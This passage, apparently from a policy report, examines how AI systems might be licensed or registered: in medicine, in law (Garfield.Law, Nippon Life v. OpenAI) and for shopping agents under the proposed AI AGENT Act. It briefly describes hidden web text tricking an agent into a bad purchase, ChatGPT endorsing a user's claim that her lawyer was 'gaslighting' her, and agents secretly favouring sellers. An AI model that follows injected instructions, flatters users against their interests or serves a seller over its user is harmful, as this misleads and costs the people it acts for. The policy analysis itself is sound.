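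Some laws protect only titles. Oregon bars non-human entities from using nursing titles, and since January 2026 California has barred AI products from using words that falsely imply a healthcare licence. These laws resemble certification, since they do not themselves ban a chatbot from giving advice. Illinois went further in August 2025 with one of the first laws to explicitly ban AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care, according to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho, Nevada, Tennessee and Utah had also passed laws on therapy chatbots by April 2026.

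Texas lets doctors use AI but keeps them responsible. They must stay within the scope of their own licence and review the records that AI helps to create, according to the American Medical Association. They must also tell patients when AI plays a part in their care.

California's consumer protection agency argues that licensing laws already apply to AI. Its secretary, Rohit Chopra, said in November 2026 that "there is no AI exception" for companies in fields such as medicine and banking, and that the agency was considering going to court (EconoTimes, *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules*, 2026). He did not name a company or a violation.

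This approach needs no new legislation, but someone must still decide when a chatbot's answer becomes medical practice. A general description of eczema is information, but telling a particular patient that their rash is eczema and which cream to use looks much more like a doctor's work. If a court drew the line there, many ordinary chatbot conversations could count as medical practice, and under present law there would be no licence for the company to apply for.

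### What an 83% score can show

In October 2026 *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a set of more typical emergency cases it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

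The physicians got 22% of the difficult cases right from memory and 36% with textbooks and online references, which narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47. The remaining gap is large, but the physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would usually send such cases to specialists or a team.

The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO can diagnose a patient from a well-documented case. It does not test whether the system can examine someone, choose a good treatment or draw out an important symptom that a frightened patient leaves out. The journal also selects unusual cases, so they are little help in estimating how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. The emergency cases partly address that problem, but they too were simulations, and the study did not measure whether patients recovered in either set.

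Medical examinations have many of the same limits, which is why no state licenses a doctor on an examination alone. The study is best compared with passing the examination. Microsoft's next step resembles the start of supervised training. Patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, will talk to MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations.

A licensing board would also need to know exactly which system had passed. Microsoft tried MAI-DxO with models from several developers, and much of its improvement came from better underlying models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A licence for MAI-DxO would therefore mean little unless it named the models the system could use.

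Results like these also cast doubt on human review, the safeguard Utah relies on. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argued that AI might soon give better care alone than with a physician, and that human oversight could make care worse, according to Medical Economics. For example, if an AI system gets 83 of 100 diagnoses right, and a supervising doctor corrects four mistakes but replaces six right answers with wrong ones, the score falls to 81. John Whyte, the head of the AMA, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

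Whyte's point matters for much of a doctor's work, but it does not show whether review improves a particular decision. Utah could help answer that by recording every case in which a physician overrules the AI and tracking what happens to the patient, since a high rate of agreement cannot show which of them was right when they disagreed.

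## Could an AI system be licensed to practise law?

No authority appears to have licensed an AI system to practise law, but regulators in England have licensed law firms built around AI, and some American states have relaxed their rules for legal software. In most American states the supreme court decides who may practise law, so an agency could not bypass lawyers as easily as Utah officials bypassed the medical board when they began their prescription pilot.

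### Who may practise law

To become a lawyer in an American state, an applicant must usually earn a three-year law degree, pass the bar examination and be found to have good character. Anyone else who practises law risks a charge of unauthorised practice, which can be a crime in Utah. Utah's definition of practising law includes advising another person, or drafting documents for them, by applying the law to their particular circumstances. A chatbot that reads a tenant's lease and drafts a reply to the landlord fits that definition.

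The ban on unlicensed practice was once much looser. An 1842 law gave every New Hampshire citizen over 21 the right to practise (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it. Lawyers faced stronger competitors once corporations began to sell legal services, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from doing so.

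Most states also bar non-lawyers from owning a share of a law firm. This stops AI companies from hiring lawyers to check a chatbot's answers and selling the result as legal advice.

England and Wales restrict particular activities instead. Only authorised people and firms may conduct litigation, appear for a client in most courts or do four other kinds of "reserved" work. Anyone, including a software company, may give legal advice.

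### Which of a lawyer's duties could software perform?

An AI system could meet the examination requirement, since OpenAI's GPT-4 scored high enough on the Uniform Bar Examination in 2023 to pass in every state that used it. The character check is harder to adapt, because examiners look into an applicant's past debts, convictions and dishonesty, and a newly released model has no such history. They could examine the developer's record instead.

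A company can partly protect confidentiality by encrypting conversations and refusing to train on them. But a client's conversations with a lawyer also have legal privilege, which usually prevents an opponent from demanding to see them. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York refused to extend attorney-client privilege to a defendant's conversations with Claude because Claude is not an attorney. Other judges have protected AI conversations under a separate rule that covers preparation for a lawsuit.

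A lawyer's duty of loyalty is hard to apply to AI because it is unclear what counts as one agent. A lawyer normally can't act for both sides in a dispute, but a chatbot could advise a landlord in one session and the landlord's tenant in another. If a licence covered the whole model, a literal reading of the conflict rule would bar it from a great many cases. Licensing each session separately would make the rule easier to meet, though the company running the chatbot might still hold both sides' confidential information.

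Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour. They may not knowingly make a false statement to a judge, and if a client lies in evidence, they may have to reveal it. Software can check that every case it cites exists, but a company might hesitate to sell a product that would report its own user to a judge.

Discipline is the part of licensing that most clearly presupposes a person. A court can fine a lawyer, jail them for contempt or take away their livelihood. Swisher, in *The Right to (Human) Counsel*, argues that the profession's ethical rules assume human practitioners and are not ready for AI systems that do most of the work. For now, regulators avoid the problem by holding a human lawyer responsible. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, include one on verifying work done with AI.

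### Garfield.Law and the licensed firm

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law as the first purely AI-based firm to provide regulated legal services in England and Wales. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first letter to a small claims trial. Philip Young, an experienced commercial litigator, founded it with a quantum physicist.

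Approval took eight months. According to the Law Gazette, the regulator barred the system from proposing case law, where language models often invent sources, and required the client's approval for every step. Client approval is better at catching errors of fact than errors of law. A builder will notice if a letter claims the wrong sum, but probably not if it relies on the wrong legal rule.

The licence belongs to the company. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* dates it to 14 March 2025 and names Young as both head of legal practice and head of finance. The licence permits five of the six reserved activities, including probate, and the entry lists only standard terms. A client who looked up the firm would therefore not learn from the entry that it relies on AI or that the AI may not propose case law.

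If Garfield harms a client, the regulator can act against the firm and its solicitors, and the firm must carry insurance. Named solicitors remain accountable for its work (Scottish Legal News, *First AI-driven law firm approved by regulator*). The regulator can also take over a failing firm's files so that its clients don't miss court deadlines. If an AI system held its own licence and was suspended, all its clients would need a new adviser at once, unless the law required someone to be ready to take over.

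In June 2026 Garfield won a trial against a solicitor and a barrister, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026). The win is an achievement, but one trial cannot show how well the firm serves its other clients, because a strong claim can succeed even with mediocre preparation.

The SRA has since authorised other firms that rely on software. LawFairy assesses immigration cases for £149 by following fixed rules that its developers wrote, and uses generative AI only to help with the interface. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes a Swiss man whose human adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy identified the right one, and a solicitor then handled the application until it was approved. An SRA spokesperson said the regulator had authorised LawFairy "in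 the same way we authorise any law firm", according to the International Bar Association's *UK's SRA takes unprecedented approach in authorising AI-enabled law firms*. A third firm, Conclusive Legal, opened in November 2026 with fixed prices for litigation and describes itself as "human first", according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

Many companies that offer legal help in England need no licence. In late 2026 the British government gave four examples of companies using AI to widen access to justice, and three of them were unregulated (Rose, 2026, *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*). One of the three, Contend, has an AI assistant that explains people's rights and helps them prepare documents. Its users get cheap help, but they cannot take a complaint to the Legal Ombudsman, which deals only with regulated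 providers.

### Utah and Arizona relax the rules

In 2020 Utah's supreme court opened a regulatory sandbox in which companies could offer legal services that would otherwise count as unauthorised practice. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) traces the sandbox's design largely to a 2019 model by Hadfield and Lucy Ricca. The pilot ends in 2027.

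Early complaint figures were low. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) reported 11 complaints by June 2022, or one for every 2,123 services. Six were about possible harm from the service itself, and the other five were about matters such as a provider's tone.

These figures are very limited evidence about AI. According to a draft report in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) papers, only one company won sandbox approval for a service with minimal or no lawyer involvement, and it withdrew before launching. Capable AI systems arrived around 2025, and consumers got them directly from companies that had never applied to the sandbox.

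Complaints are also a poor measure of legal harm. One of the three harms listed on the Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* is that a consumer failed to use their legal rights "through ignorance or bad advice", and that consumer may never find out. Ordinary law firms have no comparable reporting system, so nobody can tell whether the sandbox companies did better or worse than lawyers.

Arizona has let nonlawyers own law firms since 2021, although each firm still needs a lawyer responsible for compliance. LawNext's *Arizona Republic investigation finds consumer harm, loopholes and conflicts of interest* (2026) describes firms with profit-focused investors, many consumer complaints and weak oversight. Earlier data had looked better. LawNext also reports only 20 consumer complaints across Utah's whole sandbox, and formal discipline against two Arizona firms over procedure and oversight.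 Both accounts may be accurate, because a few bad firms can hurt many clients without much effect on a statewide total. An AI company could own a law firm under Arizona's rules, but permission to own a firm is not a test of the quality of the firm's advice.

### Exempting software, or licensing it

Utah's working group now recommends exempting legal software from the ban on unauthorised practice if it carries clear warnings. Users would have to be told that the tool is not a lawyer, that it can make mistakes and that what they tell it is not confidential. The group has not decided whether a human lawyer must also be involved.

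Texas legislators passed a similar exemption in 1999, after a federal judge banned a program called Quicken Family Lawyer, though the working group calls the exemption recent. Colorado has kept its ban but promised not to prosecute developers who meet certain conditions, such as making reasonable efforts to reduce errors. EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (2026) dates that policy to September 2025.

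In Friedman's terms, the Texas and Utah approach turns licensing into something close to certification for software.

| Approach | What the authority approves | Who answers for bad advice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| License the firm | A company with named lawyers | The firm and its lawyers | Garfield.Law |
| Relax the rules under supervision | A company and its business model | The company | Utah's sandbox |
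| Exempt software with warnings | Nothing in advance | The company, if a user can sue it | Texas |
| License the system | A particular AI system | Unsettled | None yet |

Some legal scholars want regulators to test legal AI assistants and let those that pass advise people who have no lawyer. Utah's working group expects that fully autonomous legal services may one day seek licences, and suggests that Utah could be an early state to consider them. The group would have the court work with the state's AI office on this rather than keep the sandbox open for it. The office had five staff for three companies, while the sandbox mostly had two full-time employees and no technology experts.

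A licence for the system would show that a particular version had passed a test, which Garfield's licence does not show. But the system would need retesting whenever the model changed, and the regulator would still need a company to fine and an insurer to pay claims. A system licence therefore makes more sense as an addition to a firm's licence than as a replacement.

New York legislators are considering a bill that would hold companies liable for chatbots that give legal advice, rather than license the chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objects that the bill borrows a rule that applies only to a "natural person". A court could probably overcome this objection, because the bill's test is whether the conduct would be unlawful if a person had done it. The bill also does not clearly distinguish legal information from legal advice,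 which is a harder problem.

### The cases against DoNotPay and OpenAI

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the product's work. In January 2025 the commissioners voted 5–0 for a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

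The order concerned advertising, so it did not decide whether DoNotPay had practised law. The law firm MillerKing had raised that question in a separate lawsuit, which the judge dismissed because the firm lacked standing to sue.

The main test case is now *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which began in March 2026 and was still pending in October. According to the insurer, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she could not. She gave his messages to ChatGPT, which agreed that he had been "gaslighting" her, and she dismissed him. A court refused to reopen the case, so she used ChatGPT to bring another. The Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* counts 44 motions and similar filings in the second lawsuit alone, plus 14 requests for the judge to take notice of particular facts. One filing cited a case that apparently does not exist.

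Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from giving legal assistance in Illinois. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT helps people without lawyers and cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon answers that it is suing OpenAI, which it says is responsible for its product.

A lawyer quoted by Thomson Reuters argues that AI cannot commit unauthorised practice because it is not a person. Even if that argument protects ChatGPT, it does not protect OpenAI. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that the seller of an online bankruptcy program had practised law without a licence because the program made legal choices for its users. Illinois's 1917 ban on corporations practising law also seems to apply to OpenAI, but Kalish points out that Nippon, in its case against OpenAI, relied on the older law about unlicensed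 individuals. A victory for OpenAI might therefore protect its competitors less than they hope, because it might not settle whether the 1917 ban applies to them.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the case as a matter of product design and blames OpenAI for building a system that does not refuse requests that go beyond legal information into legal practice. Refusing would have spared Nippon some of its costs, but it would also turn away people who have nobody else to ask.

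### Bad advice or no advice

In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of the civil legal problems that had substantially affected them. Some people without lawyers already use AI. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers.

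The help is improving. On 200 legal research questions, AI products scored 74% to 78% and lawyers working without AI scored 69%, according to results published in October 2025 by the testing company Vals AI. Newer models probably do better. But the questions, like Microsoft's medical cases, already set out the facts, whereas a real tenant may leave out the date on the eviction notice. Research questions also don't test whether an adviser will tell a client to give up.

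The test in Utah's sandbox was whether a service was better than the "absolute nothing" that many people have now. That comparison is fair for someone who cannot afford a lawyer, but it does not fit Dela Torre, who had a lawyer and, according to Nippon, dismissed him after he gave her correct advice.

It also leaves out the costs to opponents. Suppose creditors sue 1,000 people for $2,000 each, and 400 of them have a good defence. Without help, 100 of them use it, while with a chatbot 280 do. The extra 180 people avoid paying a total of $360,000 that they did not owe. If just one of the other 600 users cost an opponent the $300,000 that Nippon claims, that would offset five-sixths of the gain. Such cases are probably much rarer than one in 1,000, but nobody has measured how often they happen.

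Warnings do little for either victim. Under Utah's proposed exemption, users could still sue over bad advice, but the working group accepts that people who cannot afford a lawyer may be unable to afford a lawsuit either. Compulsory insurance would ensure that a small developer could pay a successful claim, but it would not remove the cost of bringing one.

Colorado's promise not to prosecute excludes matters involving imprisonment, safety or child custody, which limits the damage. The exclusions do not include eviction, although a tenant who misses a court deadline because of a chatbot's mistake can lose their home within weeks.

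## How would an agent prove its registration, and how could it be withdrawn?

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent has a second or two to accept or refuse it. In that time the shop needs to find out whether the agent has a valid registration, what its user has allowed it to buy, and whether either permission has since been withdrawn. Banks and secure websites already use most of the tools needed for these checks.

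### One purchase from instruction to receipt

Suppose a customer asks her agent to buy six chairs by Friday for no more than $600. The purchase could run as follows:

1. The customer's phone shows her the limits and she approves them. The phone then produces a signed mandate, which names the agent, the goods, the maximum price and the end date.
2. The agent finds chairs for $540. It signs an order and sends it to the shop with the mandate and a credential from the registrar, which confirms that the company behind the agent is on the register.
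3. The shop's software checks the signatures on all three documents and compares the order with the mandate.
4. The shop checks that the registrar has not revoked the registration and that the customer has not cancelled the mandate.
5. The customer's bank releases a payment that works only for this shop and this amount.
6. The shop returns a signed receipt, and both sides keep copies of everything.

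A digital signature depends on two linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key to produce a signature for a document, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. If someone changes $600 to $6,000 after signing, the check fails. The shop can also send a new random number for the agent to sign with each order, which stops a thief from placing the order again by resending old messages.

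The shop still has to trust someone to say whose keys these are. In this example, the registrar vouches for the company's key and the bank for the customer's. The signature then shows that someone with the private key approved exactly this text, but not whether the key was stolen or the agent chose well. If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into paying $599 for six flimsy chairs, the order still passes every check, and the customer's limit only caps her loss.

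The agent can pass on part of its authority by adding another signed mandate. It might give a delivery agent permission to spend $40 with a courier, and attach the customer's original mandate. The courier's software can check that each mandate in the chain grants no more than the one before.

These records help if the chairs arrive in pine and the customer says she asked for oak. If her mandate was only for "six chairs", the agent stayed within its authority, so her complaint is probably against the company that provides the agent. If it was for "six oak chairs", the shop accepted an order that it could see exceeded the agent's authority.

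### How does a shop learn that a credential is out of date?

A credential looks the same after the registrar revokes it, so a shop has to check its status separately. The shop can ask the registrar at every sale, or regularly download a list of revoked credentials.

The World Wide Web Consortium published a standard for such lists in 2025. Each credential has a numbered position in a string of zeros and ones, where a one can mean that the issuer has revoked it. The shop downloads the whole string, which has at least 131,072 positions, and checks the position for the agent's credential, so the registrar can see that the shop fetched the list but not which agent was trying to buy something.

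The drawback is that the shop's copy of the list goes out of date. Suppose an agent makes 20 transactions a minute. If shops refresh their lists every hour, the agent can make up to 1,200 transactions after the registrar revokes it, compared with up to 100 if they refresh every five minutes. Credentials that expire after five minutes would set the same limit without a list, but an agent working 24 hours a day would need 288 of them each day.

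Even an hour is short compared with the time it can take to notice a problem. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach. An agent making 20 transactions a minute would make about 1.56 million in that time, so detecting problems sooner would usually prevent more harm than updating the lists faster.

A shop also needs a rule for when it cannot reach the register. Web browsers had the same problem when checking whether a secure website's certificate was still valid, and many loaded the page even if the check failed. In 2012 Adam Langley, a security engineer at Google, compared this to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because an attacker who controls the connection can block the check. Refusing every unconfirmed order protects better against fraud, but an outage would then also block honest orders. A shop could reasonably accept a $20 order using an hour-old list and require a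 live check for a $20,000 one.

### Schemes that already exist

Card networks began to admit shopping agents in 2025. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa-approved agents sign their requests to a shop's website, which helps the shop tell them apart from malicious bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them tokens that replace the customer's card number and work only within limits the customer has set. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which card companies helped develop, uses signed mandates much like the one for the chairs.

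Banks, shops and card networks have a reason to make these programmes work, because fraud costs them money. But the programmes cover only the payments and agents that their owners accept, and a network can set its admission rules to suit its own business.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the public blockchain Ethereum, takes the opposite approach and lets anyone register an agent without permission. It sets up separate registers for agents' identities, feedback from their users and the results of outside checks. Each agent gets a lasting number, but that number need not lead to anyone who can be sued. ERC-8004 warns that one operator could create many fake agents to inflate a reputation. An entry is also a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer could acquire an agent's good record along with its number.

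The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on how organisations could use existing standards for logins and permissions to identify their agents and control what those agents may do. NIST's work could help make credentials compatible across registers, but NIST does not admit agents to trade.

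| Scheme | Who can join | Who can withdraw an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard programmes | Agents that the network accepts | The network |
| ERC-8004 | Anyone who pays the blockchain's fee | No central authority, though others can ignore the agent |
| NIST's work | Nobody, because it produces standards and guidance | Nobody |

### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act is the most detailed American proposal for a public register of this kind. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as a bill, S. 5051, on 21 July.

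The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) applies to online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. These could be shops, social networks, personal finance services or AI services. Their users would have the right to appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, manage accounts and handle posts for them, but the agent could do only what the user could do.

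A company that provides agents would have to register with the FTC before any of its agents used the special interface that each platform must maintain. The register would list providers, so one entry could cover millions of agents. A person who runs an agent only for their own use also counts as a provider and would have to register.

The FTC could let providers register by declaring their own compliance, known as self-attestation. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not clearly prevent a provider from operating in the meantime, so an agent might handle people's bank accounts for six months before anyone checked the declaration.

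The draft tells the FTC to evaluate each registration but does not expressly let it refuse one, so it is hard to say whether the scheme is registration or licensing in Friedman's terms. In its summary of the July bill, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a register of "trusted, secure AI agents" and a regulator quick enough to "approve" new services. A register based on self-attestation would not justify calling the agents "trusted".

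Certification bodies would publish standards at least as strict as the Act and regularly assess the providers they certify. A certified provider would be presumed to comply, though the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. The FTC could not approve a certifier that a single provider or platform owns, or that gets most of its revenue from one. But a certifier that earned a quarter of its revenue from each of four large providers would qualify, and might be reluctant to fail any of them.

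### What the agent would owe its user

Under the draft, a custodial user agent must:

- protect the user's data, and use it only to provide the service, never for advertising or sale;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing the user foreseeable harm, or departing from the user's instructions or reasonable expectations;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request;
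- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and only if that agent owes the same duties.

No contract or consent form could remove these duties. They resemble those of a lawyer or trustee and are meant to prevent what Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls "double agents". For example, if an Amazon customer shopped through Alexa, Alexa would have to put the customer's interests ahead of Amazon's.

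Under the rule on passing authority, the chair-buying agent would need permission before hiring another company's delivery agent. It probably would not need permission to use sub-agents run by its own provider, although the rule's wording is ambiguous.

The draft places the duties on the agent, but software cannot pay a fine, so someone else has to be responsible for a breach. The provider must take reasonable measures to ensure compliance and is responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. An agent emptying one user's bank account may not be a pattern. But another clause requires the FTC to write rules for deregistering a provider whose agent has violated the duties, apparently even once. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a guide to the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, refers to "repeat violations". The bill should state whether a single grave breach is enough for deregistration.

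The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty for knowingly breaking an FTC rule is more than $50,000 per violation, so a provider whose breach of the rule affected 10,000 users could in theory owe more than $500 million.

These duties protect users but do little for the people on the other side of the sale. The draft would let users, large platforms and even the agents themselves complain to the FTC, but not a small furniture seller cheated by an agent. It leaves a working group of federal agencies to develop proposals for addressing harm to businesses from fraud, misuse and mistakes.

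### Registration that opens a platform's doors

Under the AI AGENT Act, registration would also give a provider a right of access. Large platforms would have to admit registered providers' agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and a platform with its own shopping agent would have to offer competitors a functionally equivalent interface. By contrast, a registered company cannot force a shop to deal with it, and a licensed doctor cannot demand a job at a particular hospital.

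Goodman traces the idea to American telephone rules. In 1968 regulators let customers attach other companies' equipment to the telephone network, and a 1996 law required telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they changed provider. Both rules required a dominant company to cooperate with its competitors.

The platform could still charge for unusually heavy use, such as an agent checking a product's price thousands of times an hour, but the fee would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. The platform would also have to file its privacy and security standards with the FTC, which would publish them.

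If a platform refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to:

1. report the reason to the FTC, which would publish the report without personal or sensitive business information;
2. tell the provider why the agent failed;
3. give the provider 14 days to fix the problem, during which the platform could keep the agent out.

The provider could also appeal to the FTC, which could order access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the information the platform submitted. The draft sets no deadline for that decision, so a new provider could run out of money while it waited, even if it eventually won.

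The right of access would reward operators for registering, and a reward is what persuaded small businesses to register in the Sri Lankan experiment. For most providers, access to platforms with 50 million customers would be worth far more than the cost of the paperwork. The right would also make the register more powerful, because a provider that lost its registration would lose the right to reach those customers.

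### From the June draft to S. 5051

The July bill keeps the draft's main structure. The official record, U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows the same stated purpose, length (25 pages) and list of federal statutes as the draft. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of S. 5051 also describes registration of providers, certifiers, duties that users cannot waive, penalties for each affected user, deregistration, and FTC review when a platform refuses access. The draft put the 14-day period in square brackets, which usually mark a provisional figure.

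Both versions direct NIST to find or develop standards for the credentials. The June draft gives it 180 days to do this for limited and revocable delegation, an agent's registration status, real-time revocation and records that others can audit. But platforms get only 120 days to publish the technical details of their interfaces, so they could have to describe their systems to competitors two months before the standards are due.

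When Warner introduced the bill, he cited the Hugging Face breach to support his proposals. The bill's security rules and records are more relevant to that kind of attack than its register of shopping-agent providers.

### Can a platform refuse an agent that will not identify itself?

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is an example of this dispute in the absence of such a law. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its shop. Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

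Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Amazon said that the assistant made shopping worse and created privacy risks, and that AI traffic forced the company to filter out fraudulent views before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. On 9 March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon. The court held that the assistant needed Amazon's permission even if the account holder had agreed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

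The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, overturned the ban on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the hacking law applies to such agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win because it is the user, helped by Perplexity's tool, who accesses Amazon's computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

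Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit continues in the district court.

The ruling matches the *Restatement*'s view that a program is the user's instrument, but it does not give agents a general right to enter websites. According to Retail Insight Network, the judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and left open liability under other laws. Amazon could still try technical barriers or other legal claims.

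The ruling also exposes a gap in Warner's bill. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill creates a separate entrance for agents but does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and enters as the user. The June draft requires registration only for agents that use the separate entrance, and it defines a custodial user agent as one that acts in a "transparent" manner. The provider of an assistant like Comet's could therefore argue that the assistant needs no registration. Many large providers might still prefer the separate entrance, because a platform could not block them there without giving reasons. But providers that wanted to avoid the duties to users could keep using the browser, and the register would then miss the agents that are hardest to identify.

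### Is the technology ready?

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, thinks the Act requires things that engineers cannot yet deliver: reliable records of what an agent did and why, a way for users to cut off an agent's authority, and better security. Agents make errors that compound over many steps, and when several agents interact, nobody may be able to trace a bad result to the one responsible. She does not think these problems defeat the proposal, because government can push companies to develop better auditing.

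Her objection is weaker for some of these requirements than for others. The June draft would require records of an agent's actions, which are much easier to keep than a reliable account of its reasons. The signed order for the chairs shows what the agent bought, even if nobody can explain why it chose that shop. Revoking authority does not require the agent's cooperation, because a platform can reject its credential.

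Security is a more serious problem, because agents are vulnerable to prompt injection and sellers will have a strong incentive to attempt it. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that forcing platforms to admit outside agents may give attackers more ways to attack. A low spending limit and required confirmation of unusual purchases would reduce the harm, but agents would still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

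The duty of loyalty is also hard to test. A customer may care about price, quality, ethics and style, and may not have told the agent how to weigh them. Goodman notes that if the agent picks an expensive chair, it may be hard to tell an honest mistake about the customer's taste from a secret preference for the seller. A regulator could look for patterns across thousands of purchases, since honest mistakes should not consistently favour one seller.

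### Revocation as an off-switch

Hadfield argues that a register gives governments an off-switch if the law requires counterparties to check it. An official can revoke a dangerous agent's registration without finding the computer it runs on or persuading its operator to shut it down. Banks, suppliers and platforms then refuse to deal with the agent. The software may keep running, but it can no longer lawfully buy, sell or hire.

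This works only as far as counterparties check, and the June draft does little to make them check. It forbids an unregistered provider from using the platforms' special interfaces, but says only that platforms "may" refuse the provider's agents, without requiring them to. It gives no role to platforms with fewer than 50 million customers. Hadfield's version would need a penalty for businesses that admit an agent whose registration has been revoked.

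Several parties could also cut off an agent without any decision by the government, and each would stop something different:

| Who acts | What they withdraw | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The mandate | One agent's dealings for that user |
| The bank or card network | The payment token | Payments by that route |
| The platform | Access | The agent's activity on that platform |
| The FTC, under the Act | The provider's registration | The right of access for all the provider's agents |

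Deregistering a provider can disrupt far more users than its agents harmed. If a provider has two million users and its agents cheat 50 of them, deregistration stops all two million from using their agents on the platforms that enforce it. Some of those agents may be halfway through booking a flight or returning faulty goods. An order that blocked new purchases but let agents cancel bookings and collect refunds would do less damage.

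The law would also have to decide who bears the loss when a shop accepts an agent's order a minute after its registration is revoked. Agency law protects outsiders who reasonably rely on authority without knowing it has ended. A similar rule could protect any shop that had refreshed its list within the required time, which would give shops a reason to keep checking.

### Wrongful revocation and the right to appeal

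Any system that refuses revoked agents will sometimes refuse valid ones. Suppose shops make 10 million checks a day and nearly all the requests are valid. At a false refusal rate of 0.1%, they would turn away about 10,000 valid requests a day. At 0.3%, E-Verify's rate of mistaken mismatches in 2010, they would turn away about 30,000. If only 1,000 of the daily requests came from revoked agents, about 10 of every 11 refusals would be mistakes even at the lower rate.

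Most of those mistakes would be minor, since a customer could buy the chairs herself, but a mistake about a whole provider could destroy its business. Merchants that take card payments already face this risk. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants whose banks have terminated their accounts, and an entry normally lasts five years. Other banks check the list and often refuse anyone on it. A merchant that considers its entry unfair usually has to persuade the bank that listed it to remove the entry.

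The June draft gives providers more protection against platforms than against the FTC. If a platform refuses a provider, the provider gets reasons, time to fix the problem and an appeal, but the draft leaves the procedure for deregistration entirely to future FTC rules. A court should still be able to review a deregistration under ordinary administrative law, whereas Delaware's draft is meant to prevent courts from reviewing the dissolution of an AIC.

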